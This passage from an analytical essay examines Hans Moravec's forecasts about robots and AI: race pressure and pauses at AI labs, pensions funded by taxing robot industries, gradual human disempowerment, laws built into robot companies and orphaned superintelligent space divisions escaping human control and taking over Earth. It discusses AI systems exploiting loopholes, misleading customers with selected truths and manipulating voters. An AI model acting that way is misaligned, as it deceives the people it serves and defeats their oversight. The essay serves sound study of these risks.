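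These pauses show that a company can stop for a while without disaster, but none was long enough to test premise 4 properly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead the Chinese by more than six to 12 months, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. He called the six-week delay "very substantial in a race". But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, even a company that stopped work completely for six weeks would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's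 pace.

Investors weren't scared off either. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But one day's trading in a new stock is weak evidence, and buyers may have had other reasons.

Amodei also argues that competition can reward caution. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. If he is right, competition does not always favour the fastest firms. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that this happens but doubts that it makes up for the harm Anthropic does by staying at the front, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He also considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate.

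Several companies went further and asked for limits on everyone. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed the idea, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei proposed compulsory audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training. OpenAI's leaders suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that some employees at the two companies wanted to stop training new models altogether.

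Amodei wanted a law because, he said, only a law could "ensure universal compliance". This is what one would expect if Moravec was right that competitors cannot slow down alone, but wrong to conclude that the change could not be stopped. They may still welcome a rule that slows them all. But eleven weeks after the first essay, there was no such law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the costs of compliance and small ones cannot. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed other obstacles, including the profits at stake and a White House that did not want to lose its lead over China.

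In September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

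At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries had objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

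Bessent said after the summit that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He saw no conflict between these positions, and they are compatible, because a government can keep a person in charge of its weapons and warn its rival of accidents while building the most capable systems it can. The two countries would refute premise 4 only by accepting a limit that set them back in the race, and they have not done so.

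It is also unclear how much of the resistance to stopping comes from rivalry. Amodei wrote that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first, rivalry, is Moravec's reason. Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, a treaty that everyone could verify would remove the main obstacle. If not, he has to defend his belief that AI can be built safely, and Zvi found no argument for that in the essay.

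### Would a permanent halt mean extinction?

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the companion to the 1978 essay, Moravec called any attempt to hobble the growth of our culture "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide". His list of disasters for premise 5 includes a deadly virus, an asteroid, the Sun going nova and a black hole that swallows the galaxy. The nova is an error, because the Sun is not the kind of star that becomes one, although it will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years by growing brighter. The list also includes an invasion from space by a culture that did not slow its own evolution, which is the rivalry argument on a larger scale.

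The remaining dangers are real but slow. Our species is about 300,000 years old. If natural disasters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in any given century, our chance of lasting this long would have been 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so the true risk is probably lower. We should be a little careful with this inference, since nobody would be here to make it if our ancestors had died out. But asteroids as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs seem to strike about once in 100 million years, or one chance in a million per century.

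Even at the pessimistic figure of 1 in 1,000, waiting 50 years would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If people could use those years to reduce the danger from the machines by more than that, waiting would be safer. Human-made dangers that could arrive within decades, such as nuclear war or engineered viruses, are a stronger argument for speed. Moravec did not include them here, and it is very unclear whether faster progress in AI would reduce them, because a machine that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a virus.

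Moravec wrote that by growing fast enough, a culture "has a finite chance of surviving forever". He was right in principle, provided the risk of extinction falls quickly enough. If the risk in century *n* is 1/*n* from the second century on, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is 1/*N*, which shrinks towards zero. If the risk is 1/*n*² instead, the chance never falls below one half. A civilisation does therefore need to bring its risks down fast eventually, which is a good argument against stopping forever. It is a poor argument for hurrying, because starting 50 years late adds only the risk from those 50 years.

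People could also give up thinking machines without giving up all technology. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, without needing a machine as intelligent as a human.

Premise 5 also does not establish who survives if we do not halt. In the companion essay, Moravec expected the ratio of people to machines to approach zero, so humans might vanish whether or not we halt. Those who wanted to keep up with the machines could try uploading. For the rest, he suggested the machines would have reason to preserve a record of our minds and genes, from which real people "could then be reconstituted if an appropriate circumstance ever arose".

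## How would market competition shape robots on Earth?

In 1978 Moravec thought people could either stand aside for the machines or join them. By 1993, in *The Age of Robots*, he had added a third option, living off them. He still expected robots to do almost every job more cheaply than people could. But he now thought voters could tax the companies that used robots and share out the money, so that competition between those companies would support people instead of ruining them.

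### How the money stops coming back

Factories also put people out of work two centuries ago, when they ruined cottage industries and left millions of home workers competing for too few jobs. Political reform later halved working hours, so factories needed more workers and had to pay them better. Moravec did not think shorter hours could solve the problem again, because robots would be so capable that the average working day would have to fall to practically zero.

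People might move into services instead, until nearly everyone worked "to amuse other humans" while robots ran the farms and factories. Moravec saw a problem with this. A singer can buy bread today because people who work in farming and manufacturing buy concert tickets. Robots don't buy tickets, so as they replace those workers, the singer keeps paying for bread but gets less and less of the money back.

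At present, most of the money people spend comes back to them as wages. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and that share has hardly changed in over a century, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If wages were people's only income and labour's share fell to 5%, $100 spent in shops would return as $5, and that $5 as 25 cents. Moravec called the end point a "ridiculous extreme", in which robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could buy.

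Moravec explained that companies would still have owners long after the last employee had left. These shareholders would collect dividends and spend some of the money on services. The result would resemble feudal society, with robots as the serfs and capital in place of land. Most people would make a living by serving the rich or one another. Moravec doubted that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would put up with this.

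In *Robot*, Moravec pictured the workforce as a triangle, with many low-skilled jobs at the base and a few elite ones at the tip. Robots would enter at the bottom and push people up and eventually out through the top. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, thought computers were already replacing middle managers and skilled production workers instead, and expected them to drive people out at both ends of the triangle. Case's prediction looks more accurate now that AI can do more office work than housework.

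Moravec was wrong about one early sign. In *Superhumanism*, the science fiction writer Charles Platt reports that Moravec told him in 1995 that European unemployment had reached about 15% and that "essentially this will never reverse". In the mid-2020s, unemployment in the European Union was about 6%. This does little to weaken his theory, since he did not expect robots to be better than people at every job until around 2040.

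### A pension from birth

In the early 1980s James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Most people would live on the income, and anyone who squandered the stock could still work for others. Moravec thought the United States was already partway to this arrangement, because the public indirectly owned most of the country's capital through private pension funds.

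Moravec's own plan used Social Security, the American state pension, which mainly passes money from today's workers to today's retirees, although people think of it as a savings fund. He expected that general taxes would have to top it up once the baby boomers retired. Congress could then keep increasing the subsidy, pay for it by taxing robot industries, and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". He liked the word "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), a shorter version of the essay, kept the pension and dropped Albus's trusts.

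So far the retirement age has risen instead. Americans could draw a full pension at 65 in 1993, but anyone born in 1960 or later has to wait until 67.

The choice between stock and a pension matters more than Moravec suggested. A shareholder owns part of a company and can refuse to sell, whereas a pension is a government promise that a later government can change.

### Marsupials in a free market

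In *Robot*, Moravec gave a blunter reason for taxing the machines. South America was once cut off from the north and had many kinds of marsupials, mammals that usually carry their young in a pouch. After the isthmus of Panama rose, by his account, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems crossed over and eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He wrote that "in a completely free marketplace" superior robots would surely do the same to us. Joy (2000) quoted the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, as part of his case against building the machines.

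Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and would bid up prices until people could not afford to live, even if no robot attacked anyone. For example, it takes roughly a fifth of a hectare of cropland to feed one person. American farmers pay about $400 a year to rent a hectare, so one person's share costs about $80. If a robot company could earn enough from solar panels and computers to offer $100,000 a hectare, that share would cost $20,000. Phones and furniture might be almost free by then, but a pension that kept up only with their prices would not cover food.

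The fossil record is more complicated than Moravec's story. The exchange of animals between the continents lasted millions of years, and South America's large pouched predators seem to have died out before their northern counterparts arrived in large numbers. Some southern animals did well, including opossums, which still number about a hundred species in Latin America and have one species that has spread as far north as Canada. Moravec's economic argument does not depend on the marsupials, but it overlooks that people already own the land and would get richer as its price rose. The robots would first squeeze out people with nothing to sell, and later the families of those who had sold their land.

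Moravec thought we had some "breathing room" because real markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes, and by taxing robot industries they could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. On his theory, people would need taxes and law for survival as well as fairness, because competition would otherwise kill us.

Robot companies' support for humans would depend on the government's power to make them pay tax. Suppose a government pays out $10 trillion in pensions, people spend it all with robot companies, and the government taxes it back to pay the next year's pensions. As a group, the companies end the year with as much money as they started with, but they have handed over $10 trillion worth of goods. A single company has to take part because it needs customers' money to pay its taxes. But if all the companies stopped paying tax together, they could lose every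 human customer and be better off.

### What robot companies would compete for

A robot company is a firm run entirely by machines. Existing law lets a corporation own property and make contracts but gives it no right to life. Competitors can bankrupt it and a court can dissolve it. Moravec expected that by the middle of this century a robot company's biggest expense would be tax and most of its income would come from "choosy human customers", so it would have to please enough of them to pay its taxes and stay in business.

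Ordinary goods would be as cheap as basic food is in rich countries today, so they would not bring in enough money. Most companies would therefore have to keep inventing things that no competitor sold. Moravec's examples include robotic playmates, personalised works of art, cures for any physical or mental complaint, and luxury trips around the solar system. Automated research would also produce better robot researchers, so competition would speed up.

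Customers would have the most influence on the robots they met. Manufacturers would style and program household machines to please buyers. The machines that mined, built and did research would work out of sight, perhaps in places too hot or poisonous for people, and physical conditions would shape them more than human taste. Customers might like a product without knowing what kind of machine had made it. Moravec thought these unseen machines would form an "ecology of artificial life".

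Companies would also sell more if they understood their customers. Moravec expected them to develop increasingly accurate models of human psychology and use them to steer people with cues and nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He did not suggest malice, since the machines would be "just doing their job". But he did not ask how this would affect his scheme, in which customers' choices decide which companies survive. If companies can shape those choices, a product people cannot stop using will do as well as one that improves their lives.

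The same customers also vote. If tax is a company's biggest expense, its most profitable use of psychology might be to persuade them that taxes are too high. Unless the law prevented this, competition would reward it just as it rewards good advertising.

Competition between places would in any case limit how heavily voters could tax companies. Moravec expected countries to matter less and people to live in "tribes", each of which would tax companies and share out the proceeds. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away and learn "modesty of expectation". Poor countries could attract robot industries with low taxes, because those industries would not need a trained workforce. Each place would have a reason to undercut the others, much as rival nations in his earlier argument had a reason not to slow down. Governments can resist this pressure to some extent. In 2021 more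 than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, although the United States later obtained an exemption for its own multinationals from the main rules.

### Laws built into the machines

In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) called it "essential" to keep fully automated companies cooperating. A government could fine, restrict or dissolve a robot company, if necessary with force bought from other robot companies. Moravec put more trust in controlling companies beforehand, through their software.

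Moravec imagined the mind of a robot company as a larger version of a fourth-generation robot's. Powerful reasoning and simulation modules would make its plans. Much simpler conditioning modules, like those that make a robot dislike collisions, would determine which outcomes the company wanted. Lawmakers would put the law into these conditioning modules so that the company would want to obey it.

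Moravec's model was the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. An Asimov robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first rule, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other rules. Moravec wanted a much longer set of laws, perhaps all of corporate law with human rights and anti-trust provisions. Each provision would have a weight to settle conflicts between them.

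Moravec predicted that such companies would have "no desire to cheat" but might find "creative interpretations" of the rules, which people would have to correct during a period of tuning. For example, a company with a built-in rule against lying to customers might mislead them by telling them only selected truths. Lawmakers could add a rule against that, but the company might then find another loophole. Asimov based many of his plots on such loopholes. Tuning works only while people can recognise a bad interpretation, and this would become harder as the companies became better than their supervisors at interpreting the law. Competition would add to the difficulty, because if two companies both obeyed the law, the one that interpreted it more conveniently would have lower costs.

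Some companies might still go bad, through accident or human malice. Moravec therefore added "police" clauses, which would make law-abiding companies join forces against an outlaw, first by refusing to deal with it and then by violence if necessary. Anti-trust clauses would stop companies from colluding and make any that grew too large split into competitors. Other clauses would limit the powers companies could sell to people, so nobody could buy a private army.

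These clauses are hard to satisfy together, because companies would need to cooperate closely enough to defeat a superintelligent outlaw without ever using that cooperation to fix prices or resist a tax. The police clauses also depend on only a few companies becoming outlaws at a time. If every company had the same core law, they could all use a loophole that one of them found.

Moravec would not give robots the vote. He saw no precedent for it and expected "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that people resist slavery because their inherited needs conflict with it, whereas engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving. He compared such robots to worker ants and bees, and to mothers who sacrifice themselves for their young. The argument fits awkwardly with his habit of calling the machines our children, because parents would not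 usually think a child's enjoyment was enough to justify designing it for lifelong servitude.

Platt's simpler objection was that the whole system still seemed unstable, because the police and anti-trust clauses were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, by Platt's account. "Everything will depend on the way in which we create it." He thought writing the laws for these machines would be the most important thing humanity ever did and would occupy the best minds of the 21st century. Even good laws might not hold for long, because a bankrupt company could leave a research division unsupervised in space.

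### Could a retired population stay in charge?

On Earth, the scheme depends on voters. Moravec called the vote "one of the very few advantages humans retain" and thought people's main political task would be to protect their retirement benefits. Today's pensioners are some evidence for his view. Most no longer work, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. In Britain, governments since 2011 have raised the state pension almost every year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. But these pensioners live among workers who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, and no country has retired its whole population.

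Moravec's own examples don't settle the question either. He admired the oil-rich Gulf states, where foreign workers do the work he expected of robots and citizens enjoy free education, free health care and undemanding government jobs. Case found the same model in *Robot*. But hereditary rulers govern these countries. In 2024 the emir of Kuwait dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, and his government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people. Moravec's other example was Switzerland, where citizens vote on new laws several times a year, but most Swiss citizens work and pay taxes. Neither example shows citizens who live on other people's labour and also control their government.

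Kulveit and colleagues make the most detailed argument that the two may not go together. They warn of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose the ability to command resources or influence events, even if no machine plots against them. In their view, people keep economies and governments serving their interests deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. A government that depends on skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to educate its citizens and keep most of them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed may matter more than voting, although it is easy to overlook because people have always been needed. Moravec's retired population would still vote and shop, but governments and economies would no longer depend on it.

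They compare a government funded by AI to a "rentier state", which gets its income from sources such as oil instead of its citizens' taxes. Such a government can ignore most people while it buys the loyalty of the elite and the army. AI might also remove its need for human soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk that rulers have to take into account. Moravec thought that machines built to enjoy serving would protect the public, but the same machines would serve a dictator just as willingly if he controlled their conditioning modules.

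The pension itself could make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that supports everyone gains economic power over its citizens while they lose their economic power over it. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was. Taxing AI would help, but higher taxes give companies more to gain by avoiding them, and a country that gives up too much growth may fall behind less scrupulous ones. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such measures to be mostly "stopgaps", and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

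Albus's trusts would make people less dependent on each year's budget, but not on the courts that enforce property rights. Even secure property may not preserve its owners' influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is somewhat encouraging, since the aristocrats didn't starve when they lost much of their influence.

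Oil money does not always weaken voters, though. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although most working-age Norwegians have jobs and pay taxes. Alaska is a closer comparison because it has had no personal income tax since 1980, has relied heavily on oil revenue, and since 1982 has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised the full amount, but legislators have usually paid less than the old formula required. Replacing politicians did not guarantee Alaskans the full payment. Alaskans also had jobs and the protection of the federal courts, which Moravec's pensioners might not have.

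The theory of gradual disempowerment also depends on AI improving until people are hardly useful for anything. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while some essential jobs still needed people, those workers could be very powerful. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. But they were bargaining for themselves, and a small group of indispensable workers might do the same while everyone else lived on a pension.

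Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that the risks Kulveit and colleagues describe are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI whose aims conflict with ours. He also argues that handing decisions to machines isn't necessarily bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that shared our aims might govern better and give us more effective control over events. Moravec could have said the same of his law-abiding companies. But a company's AI may share the company's aims without sharing its customers', and Moravec's design relies on the law to correct that. This could work only if the companies weren't already manipulating the voters who decide the law.

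Davidson also argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can study a gradual problem as it develops and respond to it, with AI to help them, whereas a coup may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone notices it. This is a good reason for optimism about the early stages, when people still have jobs and soldiers can still disobey. It is a weaker reason later, when people may see the problem clearly but have no way to make anyone act. Moravec's plan to lower the retirement age step by step would take decades, and the people best placed to insist on it would be workers whose employers still needed them enough to fear a strike.

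## What would change when robots moved into space?

Moravec's arrangements for Earth work only while robot companies need human customers and have to obey human courts. In space, machines could operate without either. He expected companies to go there for ordinary business reasons and some of their machines to end up without owners.

### Why machines would leave Earth

People in space need air, water, food, warmth and protection from radiation, and have to bring most of these with them, while a machine needs power and occasional repairs. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec pointed out that the sunlit vacuum, which kills living things, is harmless to machinery, circuits and lenses.

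In his 1978 essay, Moravec compared the American Apollo and Viking programmes. By his figures, Apollo put people on the Moon for $40 billion, and Viking landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. He argued that if the Viking landers had been as capable as people, their years on Mars would have taught us far more than Apollo did about the Moon. But the landers could not move from where they had landed, while the Apollo astronauts brought home 382 kilograms of rock and soil. Moravec also predicted that space would always have more machinery per person than Earth, and that the ratio would rise. That prediction is better supported. In the mid-2020s there were usually about ten people in orbit, along with more than 10,000 working satellites.

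Robot companies would also have reason to move to space because voters would heavily tax large or dangerous plants on Earth, and customers would keep demanding new products that required ever bigger research projects. In space, a company could build huge structures and computers cheaply and keep dangerous organisms far from anyone they might harm. Platt adds that the asteroid belt would have no rules on pollution, noise or safety.

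A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid or a minor moon, where robots would build the rest of the plant using local rock and sunlight. Moravec thought our own Moon might be off limits, especially to projects that changed its appearance. The new research division would radio its designs to the parent company and hear back about what was selling. It might also ship goods to Earth. Moravec had long been interested in this kind of transport. He told Blair that, following a suggestion by McCarthy, he had worked out the mathematics of a new version of the skyhook, a very long orbiting cable for lifting cargo.

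The taxes that support people on Earth would therefore help drive the machines into space. Governments would keep the revenue at first, because they could tax whatever a company sold on Earth, even if it was made in space. They would lose it once the machines in space no longer wanted to sell anything to people.

### How fast could the factories multiply?

Moravec wrote in 1978 that robot factories in the asteroids would grow exponentially if they reproduced faster than they wore out. He gave no rates. If, for illustration, each factory built 0.8 copies of itself a year and a tenth of all factories wore out each year, the net growth rate would be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year. A starting mass *M* would grow to *M*e^(0.7*t*) after *t* years, doubling about once a year (ln 2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.99).

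The asteroid belt has a mass of roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ times that of a 100-tonne seed. If the factories doubled their mass every year, they would match the belt in about 54 years. Ten years earlier they would still have only a thousandth of its mass, so an observer might think there was plenty of time to act.

The time this growth takes depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If each factory built 0.2 copies a year instead of 0.8, the same growth would take nearly 380 years. At 0.12 copies a year it would take nearly 1,900 years, and below 0.1 the factories would die out.

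Several things would also slow the growth:

- **Missing parts.** A factory has to make everything it contains. If it needed to import just 1% of its mass from Earth, perhaps as computer chips, the factories would need about a million tonnes of imports by the twentieth doubling. In 2025 the world's rockets carried a few thousand tonnes into orbit.
- **Poorer sites.** The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, expected colonies to use up the best resources first. They would then have to make do with asteroids that get little starlight or lack important elements.
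- **Energy.** Sunlight in the middle of the belt is about a seventh as strong as at Earth. More than a third of the belt's mass is in one body, Ceres, and nearly all of that is deep below the surface, where there is no sunlight at all.
- **Distance.** Journeys between asteroids can take months or years, so factories that had used up their own rock could hardly keep doubling every year.

Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost more than $1 billion and brought back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023. Moravec's condition for exponential growth is correct, but engineers do not know how to meet it. Even if they did, growth would slow long before the factories used up the asteroid belt.

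### How a company could lose its space division

While a parent company stayed in business, it would supervise its space division, and voters would supervise the parent. But competition would bankrupt some parents, and the research divisions they left behind in space would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", as Moravec told Platt. He coined the word "Ex" for these former divisions and for former humans who live beyond the reach of human law.

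An orphaned division would still have the laws people had built into it. Moravec expected these laws to matter less and less, partly because a machine far from people and taxes would rarely encounter situations where they applied. The division would also keep redesigning itself. On Earth, lawmakers would correct a company that interpreted its laws too creatively, but nobody would do so in space.

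Bankruptcy does not usually leave machines without an owner. When the satellite telephone company Iridium failed in 1999, its satellites came close to being deliberately destroyed in the atmosphere. But new investors bought its assets for about $25 million, after the original owners had spent some $5 billion. Creditors would surely want a superintelligent research division more than anything else a failed company owned. Countries also have to supervise what their companies do in space under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

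Unlike Iridium's satellites, a division that could make everything it needed could refuse to be sold. A sale would require it to cooperate with its new owner, so its built-in laws would have to be working properly when its parent company failed. Lawmakers could require every division to accept a new owner or shut down. Moravec did not propose this in *The Age of Robots*, although it seems an obvious precaution.

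He also did not fully explain why the laws would fade. On Earth, he wrote, properly built companies would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". A machine that cared so much about the law would presumably try to keep caring about it, and would check each new version of itself for mistakes. The laws would fade only if some mistakes got through or if less careful Exes did better than careful ones. Moravec thought that former companies would probably keep "much of corporate law" in their constitutions. But a rule against cheating trading partners would help an Ex do business with other Exes, whereas a duty to fund human pensions would only be an expense.

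*Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003) describes the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that self-reproducing machines with humanlike intelligence would colonise the galaxy while a biological species remained in charge of them. Moravec's story of the bankrupt parent is a useful objection to this view because, in the story, control ends without any rebellion or malice.

### People who give up the Earth

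Some people would want to turn themselves into machines. Moravec saw a danger in this because humans, unlike robot companies, would not have laws built into them. If governments banned the change, people would do it secretly, and their discovery could lead to very ugly confrontations. If governments allowed it freely, immensely powerful former humans might trample the planet, perhaps by accident.

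Moravec's compromise was to let people on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up the legal status of a human being, including the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up a comfortable homestead in space and complete freedom there. Voters might also let people reduce their risk by keeping one copy of themselves on Earth, altered to prefer staying, while a bolder copy left.

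The bargain protects Earth from dangerous neighbours only by moving them further away. It may also be a poor deal for the emigrants, because the money would buy a homestead but wouldn't make up for the years of growth they had missed. If established Exes doubled in size every year, a person who left ten years after an equally well-funded rival would arrive when the rival was already about a thousand times as large.

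Moravec thought that humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" before leaving might routinely be eaten, although a few could escape past the solar system's dangers, like newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea under hungry birds. Others might negotiate terms for being absorbed by an established Ex before they left. He compared these negotiators to students meeting company recruiters and to Faust inviting bids for his soul.

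### How Exes would live together

Exes would specialise. Some would defend territory near a planet, close to the Sun or out among the comets, while others would set off for nearby stars. They would trade inventions, skills and even whole personalities over a communication network. Large Exes would absorb small ones, and would sometimes divide or send out seed colonies. Parasites would evolve in both hardware and software. Many would begin as parts of a larger being, as a cancer begins with the body's own cells. Moravec compared the scene to pond water under a microscope, except that some of the creatures might be as large as planets and would keep redesigning themselves.

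Moravec thought Exes would be intelligent enough to settle most disputes by surrender, compromise or merger. They would also have reason to avoid a fight, he told Platt, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Trustworthy Exes would find more partners, since Exes would live a very long time and could remember the reputations of billions of others. He also expected former humans to remain decent, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?"

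These are good reasons for strong Exes to keep the peace with each other, but they protect weak ones much less. A war between two equally strong Exes will badly damage both, but a strong one may take over a weak one with almost no losses. Moravec wrote that an entity that fell behind its neighbours was likely to be eaten, and that a winner would reorganise its victim's matter, energy and useful thoughts for its own purposes. Some of the mergers he described as mutually beneficial might therefore benefit the weaker side only because its alternative was worse. When companies on Earth buy each other, courts make the buyer pay the shareholders, but Exes would have no courts unless they set some up themselves.

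### Could Earth defend itself?

In a single sentence of *The Age of Robots*, Moravec suggested that the "police" clauses that made law-abiding companies join forces against outlaws might be widened to support a defence of Earth.

The defenders would at first have all of Earth's industry behind them, and might see an attacker months in advance. But Moravec expected the frontier to develop faster than "Earth's tame economy". If the defenders started out a million times as strong as the Exes and doubled their strength every ten years, while the Exes doubled theirs every year, the Exes would catch up in about 22 years. The defenders could grow faster by moving into space themselves, away from taxes and restrictions, but then Earth would have to keep control of them in the same conditions in which it had lost control of the Exes.

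The Exes could harm Earth without invading it. Moravec hoped that mining robots would divert asteroids on dangerous orbits, but the same ability would let them steer asteroids towards Earth. If the Exes placed enough solar collectors near the Sun, they could also darken Earth without intending any harm.

In the early stages, the Exes might have little reason to want Earth, since it receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Concern for their reputations might also restrain them, but only if other Exes cared how they treated people who had little to trade. They might not, since a company today can clear a forest and still keep an excellent credit rating.

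Moravec did not expect the defence to last. Platt reports that he expected the machines in space to outstrip those on Earth and eventually be tempted to use the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, although he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". He wrote in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, that "tame" superintelligences could protect and support us "for a while" but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. On his assumptions, a planetary defence could only delay the takeover. The delay would be longer if growth in space were slow or if Earth allowed few Exes to form.

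### Competition between the stars

Hanson worked out in much more detail how competition might shape colonists who left the solar system. He was interested in why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but his model could apply equally well to our descendants, including Moravec's Exes.

In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star and the material around it, builds a colony there and launches more seeds. The first to arrive keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce property rights over such distances. Technology has stopped improving, and colonists' different aims shape how they colonise.

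Suppose a colony has resources *R* for making seeds, each seed requires *C*, and the colony must launch *A* seeds for one to survive the journey. The colony will then found an average of *G* = *R* / (*CA*) new colonies. If a hop of length *x* takes *T* years, including the time spent building the colony, the frontier advances at a speed of *x* / *T*. Hanson looked for the strategy that advances the frontier fastest while keeping *G* at 1 or more, so that the colonists do not die out.

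He found that *G* would be exactly 1 at the very front, meaning that however many seeds a colony there launches, on average only one succeeds. If colonies at the front could regularly start two new ones each, some could pull ahead by launching sooner or sending their seeds further and accepting heavier losses.

Sturdy seeds would be extremely valuable. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it raises a seed's chance of arriving from one in a trillion to one in a million. A colony could therefore justify putting a million times as many resources into each seed.

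Colonists who spent their wealth on anything but further expansion would fall behind in this competition. Suppose, as a made-up example, that colonies grow for 50 years and then send seeds on a 100-year flight to a star ten light-years away. If one colony spends half its wealth on art, and wealth still doubles every ten years, it needs another ten years to launch as many seeds. If its descendants do the same, after 15 hops they would be 150 years behind, which is a full generation. Those hops would cover only 150 light-years in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across. Hanson compared the advancing frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

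Moravec expected Exes to be far more diverse than life on Earth. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a plain-language version of the model, Hanson (2008) expected colonists at the very front to behave much alike, because any with a slower strategy would have fallen behind. Both predictions can be true, since colonists could differ in anything that did not slow them down, and those behind the front could live more freely.

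Moravec and Hanson disagreed more sharply about predators. Hanson assumed that a moderately developed oasis could repel invaders with few resources, because they would have to cross interstellar space. Long-range weapons might still destroy it. The first settlers who chose to stay could then hold their oasis indefinitely, and their values might survive there even if those values were uncompetitive. Journeys within the solar system are much shorter, so Moravec's predators are more plausible there.

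Hanson also thought that a strong, stable government could prevent the race, but only if it acted before too many colonists had got away. While the home economy was still growing fast, the government could send richer and more advanced expeditions to overtake anyone who broke the rules. Once growth slowed, it could no longer catch them. If Hanson is right, Moravec's offer of absolute freedom to emigrants would give up control while Earth could still exercise it.

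In Hanson's model, selection has much effect only over many generations of short hops. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts the model with long-range colonisation, which would involve few generations and so might favour different strategies. In 2008 Hanson estimated "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

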